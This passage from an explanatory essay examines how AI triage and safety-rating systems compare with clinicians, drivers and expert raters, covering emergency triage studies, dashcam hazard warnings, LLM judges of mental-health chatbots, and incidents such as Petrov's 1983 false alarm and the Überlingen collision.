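| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Asking for a letter made three models look dangerous in the first replication but made the models look safer in the second. Overall accuracy changed by less than six percentage points between formats, while the share of emergencies under-triaged varied threefold. That share is based on the same four asthma and ketoacidosis cases as the original 52%.

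Much of the difference comes from converting free-text answers into a multiple-choice letter. When the patient-style ketoacidosis message contained only symptoms, the models typically said it looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or checking was impossible. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged all the free-text answers, including their own. They had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded this advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". When the models were given the same message and had to answer with one letter, they chose the emergency room every time.

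Whether the longer answer is a dangerous mistake depends on what the patient does next. Someone who checks and gets a high reading will go to hospital, and so will someone who has no meter and follows the advice to the end. Someone who stops reading at "be seen today" may wait until the evening. About 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages contained conditional advice like this, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore don't consider their own free-text format realistic, and they want a test in which researchers script the patient's answers in advance. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, goes further and says the decisive test will be triage in the real world, where human clinicians still have the advantage.

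### What the format can't explain

The challenge shows that 52% is not a stable measure of how AI models handle emergencies, but it doesn't clear ChatGPT Health. On the asthma case with measurements, all six models chose the emergency room in both runs with the original prompt. Given the same prompt, ChatGPT Health chose a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, and it under-triaged 13 of the 16 variants of that case. Since the format was the same, the difference must come from the systems. Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded that ChatGPT Health was running on a small model, GPT-5 mini, which may be part of the reason.

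The version of the asthma case without measurements is harder to judge. With the original prompt, the six models chose the emergency room in four of 12 runs, and ChatGPT Health did so in one of 16. The physician who audited the replication also disagreed with the official answer for this patient. The three physicians who set that answer agreed closely across all the cases (kappa 0.90), but they all used guidelines that one of them had compiled. Their agreement is good evidence that they applied the guidelines consistently, but weaker evidence that other doctors would send this patient to hospital. If the official answer is wrong, nearly half of the 33 recorded misses were reasonable advice.

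The replication also found a danger that the original study had not. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis case without measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a companion's reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. Such reassurance can evidently stop some systems from recommending emergency care in a clear emergency, although it had no such effect on ChatGPT Health. Each variant was run only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a fall from eight to one is unlikely to be chance.

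### Psychiatric emergencies

A test with more emergencies produced a much lower rate of misses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), by Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, used 112 invented patients, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. Their problems included suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and confusion. For each patient, every chatbot received one message, from either the patient or someone close to them, and chose an urgency level.

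In tests run mostly in March 2026, the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the 415 responses concern only 28 patients. The chatbots did far worse on less urgent cases where the patient needed an assessment within a week, choosing the right level of urgency only 19.6% of the time. Accuracy across all four levels ranged from 42% to 72% depending on the chatbot.

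Of the 786 errors, 763 overrated the urgency of the case. Chatbots that couldn't tell mild cases from serious ones would have underrated many more, so most of the errors probably reflect a low threshold for calling a case urgent. The models that rated real patients in the Greek emergency department also tended to overrate urgency. Advice like this could fill clinics with people who could have waited a week.

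In their written reasons for the 23 misses, the chatbots gave too much weight to the absence of a classic warning sign, as ChatGPT Health did in the asthma case. They often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but chose a less urgent level because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence.

The chatbots' stated confidence didn't help identify their mistakes. They rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of all responses, including all 23 misses. ChatGPT Health gave percentages, which averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and that gap disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared responses to the same case. A patient who feels something is badly wrong shouldn't be reassured because a chatbot sounds sure that the problem can wait until tomorrow.

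The way the researchers made the test may partly explain the low rate of misses. GPT-5.4 wrote each case to fit a chosen level of urgency, and a second run of the same model rejected any that lacked enough detail to support that level. A psychiatrist then checked them all. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each case into a message, typically of more than 500 words, that had to contain every fact needed for the right answer. But someone in a manic episode is more likely to write about a business plan they think is brilliant than to list their symptoms.

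Weilnhammer and colleagues also checked their official answers against 50 outside clinicians. Two clinicians who rated the same patient chose the same level 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50, far below the 0.90 in the ChatGPT Health study. Agreement may have been lower because these clinicians had no shared file of guidelines and because psychiatric urgency is harder to judge. When at least three quarters of the clinicians considered a case an emergency, the chatbots under-triaged it 8.1% of the time. Using the clinicians' judgments instead of the official answers therefore raises the rate of misses by about half, but the chatbots still recognised most emergencies.

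### Hazards on video

A traffic recording is a firmer reference standard than a physician's opinion because it shows whether a collision happened, though not when someone should have given a warning. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) compared six AI models with people on real footage, mostly from dashboard cameras. The models and the people saw the same five seconds of video as 31 still frames, without knowing what came next. They said whether to issue a warning at that moment and rated the risk from 0 (none) to 4 (critical).

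Three people rated 150 clips that contained a hazard and 30 that didn't. Any two of them agreed on whether to warn 81.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. They warned in 25% of the hazard clips one second before the hazard's start as marked in the datasets, in 56% half a second after that start, and in 84% half a second before the accident.

People often became worried before the marked start. In 35 of 120 accident clips (29%), at least two of the three raters warned before it. Some of those warnings were probably false alarms, since at least two raters also warned early in 10% of the hazard-free clips. But a test that treats every warning before the marked start as a mistake will penalise a system for warning when people do.

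Some models warned more often than people, and others less often. One second before the marked start, Claude Opus 5.5 warned in 57% of the clips and GLM-5.3-Flash in 47%, about twice as often as people. Half a second before the accident, people warned in 84% of the clips, GPT-6 Astra in 69%, Gemini 4 Argon in 66%, Kimi-K3.1-Pro in 59%, and Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL in 19%.

Opus and Nemotron rated the risk in the scenes differently from people, which suggests that they didn't merely have different thresholds for warning. One second before the marked start, people's average rating was 0.65 and Opus's was 1.79. Just before the accident, people's average was 2.64 and Nemotron's was 0.65. The models may also have used the rating scale differently.

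To allow for that, Vasileva checked whether each rater's rating rose between one second before the marked start and half a second after it. A rise scored 1, no change 0.5 and a fall 0. Adding one level to all of a system's ratings would not change its score, unless some were already at the top of the scale. The three people averaged 0.73, and the six models scored between 0.06 and 0.18 lower. Astra and Argon scored about the same as the lowest-scoring person, and the other four models scored lower than all three people.

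### Erasing the hazard

An early warning could mean that a model detects a hazard before people do, or that it warns whenever traffic is busy. To tell these apart, Vasileva used video-editing software to erase the road user involved in the accident from 207 clips. Because any editing might affect the models, she compared the result with that of an edit that changed only the road user's colour.

Two people then checked 100 of the edited clips and found that the road user was actually gone from 81 of them. The table shows in how many of those 81 clips each model gave a warning half a second before the accident. The first column of counts is calculated from the percentages Vasileva reports. The last two columns come from the wider set of clips.

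| Model | Warned, road user recoloured | Warned, road user erased | Warned on hazard-free footage | Agreement with itself (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75 | 25 | 16% | 0.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 10 | 9% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66 | 10 | 7% | 0.87 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 52 | 10 | 9% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64 | 31 | 13% | 0.54 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 22 | 8 | 4% | 0.51 |

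All six models warned less often when the hazard was removed, so they were responding to it to some degree. Their warnings didn't clearly change in the 19 clips where the edit had failed. A person who didn't know the models' answers warned in only six of the 81 successfully edited clips. Four of those warnings were about the camera car's own path, such as a swerve to avoid a vehicle that was no longer visible. Opus also warned in three of the six clips and GLM in two, so most of the warnings they still gave after the edit were about scenes this person considered safe.

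One second before the marked start, Opus warned in about 55% of the unedited clips. Erasing the road user who was about to cause trouble cut this by 18.5 percentage points, so roughly a third of these early warnings seem to have depended on that road user. In those clips, Opus may have been right before most people were. The other two thirds had some other cause, such as dense traffic or the layout of a junction.

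Some of the disagreement is also random. When GLM and Nemotron were shown the same frames twice, each model's two sets of answers matched less well than the answers of two different people. When one of these models contradicts a person, asking it again is an easy first check.

### Perceived risk and collision risk

The people and models in Vasileva's study rated perceived risk, which is how dangerous a scene looked. The clips can't be used to measure collision risk, which is how often scenes like these end in a crash, because the researchers who collected them were looking for accidents.

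Suppose a monitor watches a million five-second stretches of driving, of which 1,000 end just before a collision. If it warned as often as the people in the study did, it would warn before 840 of the collisions. It would also give about 130,000 false warnings, because people warned in 13% of the hazard-free footage. Fewer than 1% of its warnings would come before a collision. In real driving, collisions are much rarer than one in 1,000 stretches, so the share would be even smaller.

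Many of the other warnings could still be reasonable. If a child chases a ball along the kerb and stops in time, a person who called the scene dangerous was not wrong. One uneventful outcome can't show that the risk was low, just as one healthy patient can't show that a 3% estimate was too high. Ratings of danger may also reflect how bad the harm would be, so a 1% chance of hitting the child can reasonably seem worse than a 5% chance of scraping a bumper.

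Engineers often use measurements of near misses, because crashes are too rare to count quickly. One is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. But if two cars are 10 metres apart and both travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the gap isn't closing, so the formula gives no collision. A passenger in the second car who worried about the gap would disagree with a model that relied on time to collision, and would be right to worry. If the first car brakes hard and the second driver takes one second to react, the second car covers 25 metres before it starts to slow, so with equally good brakes it needs a gap of about 25 metres to avoid a crash.

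Drivers also respond to the danger they perceive, which changes how many crashes happen. On a narrow mountain bend that looks frightening, most people slow down, so there may be few crashes. On a wide, straight road with a hidden side turning, they may keep their speed and crash more often. If a model trained on crash records rates the bend as safe and a person rates it as dangerous, both can be right, because the model's rating fits the way people normally drive there and the person's fits what would happen to someone who didn't slow down.

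## Expert ratings with no outcome to check against

When a chatbot answers a message about suicide, the only reference standard is what people think of the reply. Crashes are rare, but somebody records them when they happen. With a chatbot's reply, nobody can observe what would have happened after a different answer, and often researchers invented the message, so there is no person whose outcome could be recorded.

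### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists rated replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. They practised together for 90 minutes, then worked alone, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including the severity of any harm, its likelihood, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits.

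The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters + leftover variation)

If one psychiatrist rates three replies 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, they rank the replies identically, but the ICC is only 0.67 because the second psychiatrist's ratings are all one point higher. The three psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087 for stating limits to 0.295 for active listening, with 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood of harm. The researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor.

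An ICC also falls when the replies get similar scores, even if the raters agree closely. One psychiatrist's scores averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, which left little room for them to vary between replies. The psychiatrists' scores for a reply were typically about half a point from their average for that reply, so the low ICCs for harm may overstate how much the psychiatrists disagreed.

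The experts disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics. The average deviation was 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit disorder. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement, although its figure for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations is marginally higher than either. The gap between suicide and attention deficit disorder is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points.

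Interviews showed that the psychiatrists applied different principles. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never try again. Expert C wanted replies to allow for the user's culture and to say outright that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional.

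Expert C's last requirement accounts for much of the disagreement about limits. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on that scale. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4.

It is less clear who saw the most danger. The paper concludes that C did, because C gave the highest scores for harm. But in one place it says all the scales run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and in another it says higher scores mean more harm. If 5 was the best score, C thought the replies were less harmful than the other two raters did.

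### What an average hides

The average of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3, which would mean that the reply states its limits moderately well, but A thinks it does so well and C thinks it fails. The reply either tells the user that it comes from an AI or it doesn't, so there is no middle position. The average also depends on who is on the panel. Two psychiatrists like A and one like C would average 3.3, while one like A and two like C would average 2.7. If the pass mark is 3, the chatbot passes with the first panel and fails with the second.

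Kiana Jafari, who led the study, says in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) that averaging won't reach the truth whether there are three experts or 1,000. More experts would make the average steadier, but it would still combine incompatible rules. By the standard formula, the average of 32 psychiatrists would have a reliability of about 0.75 even on the scale for stating limits, so a second panel of 32 would probably produce similar scores. Stanford HAI also reports that more than 100 psychiatrists polled at a conference split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. A poll at a talk is weak evidence, but it suggests that the original three were not unusual.

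Averaging does reduce random errors, but the study can't show how much of the disagreement was random, because no rater rated the same reply twice. Where raters disagree on principle about whether a chatbot must identify itself as an AI, someone has to decide that question, and raters can then check whether the chatbot did so.

### A model rates the same conversations as clinicians

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a scoring guide that sets rules for this kind of decision in advance. Under its rules, a chatbot that never mentions being an AI is "suboptimal but low potential for harm", which settles the point A and C disagreed on. Six clinicians trained with the guide and received feedback as they went. Three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked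 directly about suicidal thoughts.

All three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.77, whereas it never exceeded 0.21 for the three psychiatrists. The clinicians' agreement shows that people can apply these rules consistently, though all six worked for the same company, Spring Health, and may have shared habits that other clinicians don't.

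GPT-4o then rated the same conversations with the same guide. Comparing each of its 450 ratings with those of three clinicians gives 1,350 pairs. GPT-4o understated the danger in 61 pairs (4.5%), meaning the clinician saw a high potential for harm and GPT-4o chose a milder rating. It overstated the danger in 53 (3.9%).

Those percentages look small partly because most of the ratings were mild. The clinicians saw a high potential for harm in only 322 of their 1,350 ratings, and GPT-4o understated 19% of those. Bentley and colleagues tested four models as judges against the clinicians' majority verdict, and the models caught between 77% and 85% of the harmful cases. A developer relying on one of them would miss roughly one in five of the problems clinicians would have flagged.

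Although 61 and 53 are close, GPT-4o also had a blind spot about respecting the limits of AI. On that criterion, 14% of the clinicians' ratings were "high potential for harm", compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. Most of the clinicians' objections were to chatbots that had diagnosed the user. The clinicians marked this as harmful in 27 of 270 ratings, and GPT-4o did so in 1 of 90. On guiding users to human help, GPT-4o was slightly harsher than the clinicians.

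### Agreeing with a consensus

GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, higher than the clinicians' 0.77 with one another, but the model wasn't necessarily more reliable than a clinician, because a consensus is easier to match than a single colleague. Suppose three clinicians are each right about 90% of replies and make independent errors. Any two of them will agree on 82% of replies. Their majority verdict will be right about 97% of the time, so a model that is no more accurate than they are will still agree with it on 88%. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) offers the same explanation for a model that matched people's average scores better than the people matched each other.

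Comparing individual raters is fairer. Clinicians disagreed with each other in 229 of 1,350 pairs, and GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician in 232. Adding GPT-4o as an extra rater gave an alpha of 0.76. By these measures, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

Agreeing with human raters as closely as they agree with each other is a low bar when the raters disagree widely. *EMPATH* (2026) compared a model's preferences between emotional-support chatbots with those of clinicians, in very small samples. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had 27 clinicians rate how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was in single exchanges. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers read reports of ten AI incidents and graded the severity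 of ten types of harm in each. They then discussed their differences and reached a consensus, which MIT used to score eight models.

| Study | Measure | Two people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | 0.81 (with the consensus) |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Correlation | 0.41 | 0.49 (with one clinician) |
| *EMPATH* | Same preference | 47% | 76% and 60% (with one clinician) |
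| MIT, severity of harm | Weighted kappa | 0.31 | Several models at or above 0.31 (with the consensus) |

The clinicians in *EMPATH* agreed no more often than they would by chance, so a model could exceed their agreement and still be of little use. In MIT's pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that most clearly exceeded the reviewers' agreement score of 0.31 on severity. But across all of MIT's classification tasks, it repeated its answer only 69% of the time on average.

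MIT's models did much worse at assigning incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The reviewers' kappa on this task was 0.56, and four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the models' reasoning, concentrating on the ratings that conflicted with the consensus, and proposed clearer instructions. With these, it matched the reviewers' level of agreement. But MIT tested the instructions on the same ten incidents used to write them, so the result shows only that the model could fit those ten answers. MIT plans to test the instructions on other incidents.

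The correlation of 0.49 that Weilnhammer and colleagues found between the model's ratings and clinicians' ratings is more impressive than it looks. If each clinician's rating is a shared view plus random personal error, a correlation of 0.41 between clinicians implies that each clinician's ratings correlate at √0.41, or about 0.64, with the shared view. The model's correlation with that view would be 0.49 / 0.64, or about 0.77. The model may therefore have matched the shared view, including any errors all the clinicians make, more closely than a typical clinician did.

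### Shared errors

Close agreement with clinicians is good evidence that a model can apply their rules, but much weaker evidence that the rules identify the replies that hurt people. A model that can apply the rules can still save a lot of work. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one to score 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and chatbots, far more than the project's 12 clinicians could have read.

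Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that validation and empathy, usually considered helpful, can reinforce a vulnerable user's illness. A clinician and a model might both read a warm reply to someone with delusions and call it safe. If the reply strengthened the delusion, both would be wrong, but in the study their agreement would still count in the model's favour. Clinicians' shared view of suicide risk is also doubtful. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

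*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that people will answer a question even when they have no real opinion, and matching such answers is meaningless. The paper recommends checking whether ratings change when the question is framed differently. If the same clinicians gave conflicting answers to "Is this reply safe?" and "Could this reply cause harm?", a model's agreement with either set of answers would be weak evidence that it had judged the danger correctly.

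Consulting more models won't necessarily expose a shared mistake. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) asked 14 models to check whether labels produced by other models were valid, and 26% of the invalid labels were missed by all 14. If their errors had been independent, each model would have had to miss about 91% of the invalid labels to produce that result. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot, two human raters agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading models from different companies reached 0.60. Each model agreed more with the other models than with either human, so treating the models' ratings as independent would have overstated the evidence.

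A partial remedy is to test the judge on cases whose level of danger was set in advance. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested their judge on conversations designed to be high-risk or low-risk, and it separated the two almost perfectly, with a median area under the ROC curve of 0.98. This check doesn't depend on matching clinicians' ratings, but such conversations are probably easier to judge than the ones people disagree about.

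### When clinicians disagree among themselves

Before an operation, anaesthetists grade how ill a patient is on a scale from the American Society of Anesthesiologists. Class II means mild disease, III severe disease, and IV severe disease that constantly threatens the patient's life. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (2026), Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues asked 228 anaesthetists in Denmark, England and India to grade 20 invented patients. In January 2026 they gave the same cases to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Perplexity, nine times each, and compared each model's most common answer with the anaesthetists' answers.

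The paper reports that the models matched the anaesthetists on between 15 and 18 of the 20 patients. It gives 15 for Perplexity, but its list of answers shows 18, so the counts below come from that list. If we ignore whether the operation was an emergency, the models chose a different class from the anaesthetists in seven of 80 comparisons. Six of these were among the 24 comparisons for patients on whom the anaesthetists had no clear consensus, and one was among the 56 for the other patients.

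All six concerned just two patients, and in each case the models chose the class that a large minority of anaesthetists had chosen.

| | Patient 5 | Patient 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists' main choices | III (54%), IV (35%) | III (54%), II (41%) |
| Models that departed from the majority | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose IV | ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity chose II |
| Anaesthetists who wanted more information | 25% | 13% |
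| Anaesthetists who wanted to see the patient | 41% | 31% |
| Runs in which models asked for either | Gemini 67%, ChatGPT 22%, Perplexity 11%, Claude 0% | None |

ChatGPT and Gemini graded one patient as more ill than the majority did and the other as less ill, so they weren't simply more cautious than the anaesthetists. Soerensen and colleagues conclude that these cases are ambiguous, on the border between two classes, but the descriptions may have left out facts that would have settled the matter. A clearer definition of the classes would help with borderline cases, whereas missing facts would call for examining the patient.

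The requests for more information suggest that the disagreements about the two patients have different causes. For patient 19, only 13% of anaesthetists wanted more information, compared with an average of 24% across all 20 patients, and no model asked for any. People seem to have had the facts and disagreed about what counts as severe disease. For patient 5, more anaesthetists than usual wanted to see the patient, and three of the models sometimes asked for more information, so missing facts are a likelier explanation.

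Agreement doesn't prove that the raters had enough information. For patient 12, 78% of anaesthetists and all four models chose class III, yet about a third of the anaesthetists wanted more information and about a third wanted to see the patient. The agreement shows how people and models interpret the written description, and examining the patient might change the ratings.

Models can disagree with people even when the people agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had a model and two people label how chatbots respond when users contradict them. When the two people agreed, the model matched them 84% to 96% of the time on most labels. On one label with four options, it matched them only 45% of the time, rising to 85% when the researchers merged the options into two. The model usually agreed with the people about whether a chatbot had kept or dropped its claim,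 but often disagreed with them about finer distinctions.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

A single label doesn't show whether 51% of clinicians consider a reply dangerous or all of them do. A small panel gives only a rough estimate of that share. If 30% of clinicians would call a reply dangerous, a panel of three has a 34% chance of including none of them and a 22% chance of being mostly made up of them. A panel of ten would include none of them about 3% of the time.

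*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations based on real ratings to estimate how many raters a study needs to detect that one AI model is worse than another. For every dataset, about 1,000 ratings in total, or fewer, were enough on at least one measure, but nearly always with more than ten people rating each item, rather than the usual three to five. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends spending the budget on more items if the study only checks models against the majority vote, and on more raters if it is meant to capture the range of opinion.

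Even those numbers may be too low, because they were calculated as if every rating were a separate opinion. Expert C's 332 scores of 2 were largely one opinion applied 332 times. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for raters' habits using 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. On most measures, 40 to 100 raters per conversation gave the best results with the smallest workable budget. That range is for comparing two models across many conversations, so judging whether one particular reply is dangerous might require a different number.

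Adding raters won't help if the rating form doesn't let them record what they think. Suppose a psychiatrist and a model both judge that a reply could reasonably be called either safe or dangerous. If they must choose one label, and she picks "dangerous" while the model picks "safe", the study records a disagreement even though their views are the same. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In its comparison of five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected by the paper's method.

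Statistical methods can also give some raters more weight than others. *STABLEVAL* (2026) models how reliable each rater is and how uncertain each item is, instead of taking a majority vote. But it assumes that every item has a hidden correct level. This assumption is reasonable when raters make mistakes about a fact, but doubtful when they disagree about whether a chatbot must say it is an AI. A method that treated Expert C's strictness as error would favor A's view. Replacing the raters with models could lose the disagreement altogether. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models tend to agree with one another more than people do on contested questions.

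Averaging ratings makes sense when raters share a standard but apply it unevenly. When they hold different standards, it makes more sense to keep their ratings separate, but a company must still decide whether to send each reply. It might block any reply that at least 20% of clinicians call dangerous, but a reply that 20% call dangerous doesn't necessarily have a 20% chance of causing harm. All the clinicians might put the chance at 1%, with a fifth of them considering that an unacceptable risk.

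## Incidents in which people and warning systems disagreed

Ratings of a chatbot's reply don't show whether the reply would have hurt anyone. After an accident or a near miss, investigators usually know what happened and can often work out who knew what at each moment. Their findings can include details that a count of hits and misses leaves out, such as whether the person who was right had the power to act. Two of the five incidents below involved older automation, which followed fixed rules written by engineers. Two others involved AI, and AI's role in the fifth is still unclear.

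### The missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellites were designed to detect the heat of rocket engines, and a computer turned their signals into warnings. The computer warned that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more.

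Petrov had no authority to retaliate. His job was to tell his superiors what the system had detected, and the country's leaders would then have had only minutes to decide. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. In later interviews, Petrov said he did telephone them, but to report a malfunction. No missiles arrived, and the usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

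Petrov doubted the warning for reasons that the computer didn't take into account. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew that the system was new and had faults, and ground radar showed nothing. Some invented numbers show how much the missile count could matter. Suppose an attack had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given night, and the system gave a false warning on 1 night in 1,000. The odds that a warning was real would be 1 to 100. If 1 in 100 real attacks started with about five missiles, but half of false warnings showed that few, the odds for such a warning would fall to 1 to 5,000.

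Petrov was much less sure, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50. Even at those odds, calling it false was defensible. A missed cancer is usually far worse than a needless recall, but reporting a missile attack that wasn't happening could have led the Soviet Union to start a nuclear war. If that was at least as bad as failing to report a real attack, the threshold for reporting one, F / (F + M), was 50% or higher. Keating notes that Petrov is sometimes credited with "saving the world", but nobody knows whether his superiors would have believed a report of an attack or waited for the radar.

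### The collision over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were on course to collide at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had an automated collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to calculate how soon they could collide. When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, their units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

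A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while engineers did maintenance on the telephone and radar systems. He was late to notice that the Tupolev and the Boeing were converging, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed its instruction. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but kept descending, and the controller, who couldn't see the TCAS instructions, repeated his instruction to descend. The collision killed all 71 people on the two planes.

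Everyone involved agreed that the aircraft were in danger. The disagreement was about what to do. Either instruction to the Tupolev could have worked, depending on what the Boeing did.

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends, as TCAS instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed | They pass safely | They collide |
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS instructed | They pass safely | They pass safely |

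The controller assumed that the Boeing would stay level. TCAS had coordinated its instructions to the two aircraft, so it was the better guide even though the controller had a wider view of the traffic. The Tupolev's crew could have reasoned that climbing was safe unless the Boeing's crew disobeyed their own TCAS and climbed too. But they had only seconds to decide, and the German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manuals also strongly emphasized the controller's instructions.

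In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the instruction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Engineers also improved the software so that it could better recognise when one crew was not complying and reverse the instructions.

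The rule makes both crews follow the same source, which matters more than whether that source is TCAS or the controller. It doesn't assume that TCAS judges danger better than controllers do. Petrov's situation differed because nobody else's safety depended on his obeying the computer, and he had other evidence about whether the danger was real. Someone who knew only about Petrov might conclude that people should trust their own judgement over a machine's warning, the opposite of the lesson they might draw from Überlingen alone.

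### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use AI software from Omnilert to look for guns in camera footage. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the software flagged Allen, and that Omnilert employees checked the alert and passed it on to the schools and the police. A timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) covers what happened next.

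| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police department official review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The three officials who cancelled the alert were right, and they had the authority to decide. Under the schools' procedure, safety staff either validate an alert and notify the police or cancel it, which ends the response. Other staff receive alerts only "for awareness purposes". But a principal who receives a picture of a possible gun near pupils is unlikely to treat it as mere information, and nothing stopped this principal from calling an officer.

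According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone doing that on a phone could easily overlook the separate message cancelling the alert, and the principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app, where everyone would see them in the same format, and that the schools review how many people receive them. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general also found that the schools lose control over an alert once the police are involved.

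The inspector general said that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, along with an unidentified item extending slightly beyond his fingers. A company spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. The usual description, that the software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, simplifies these accounts.

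Allen and his friends are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and said that the software considers a moving object, not a person's race or gender. Comparing false-alarm rates across racial groups would give stronger evidence than this description of the software, because software can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, and the description doesn't answer that.

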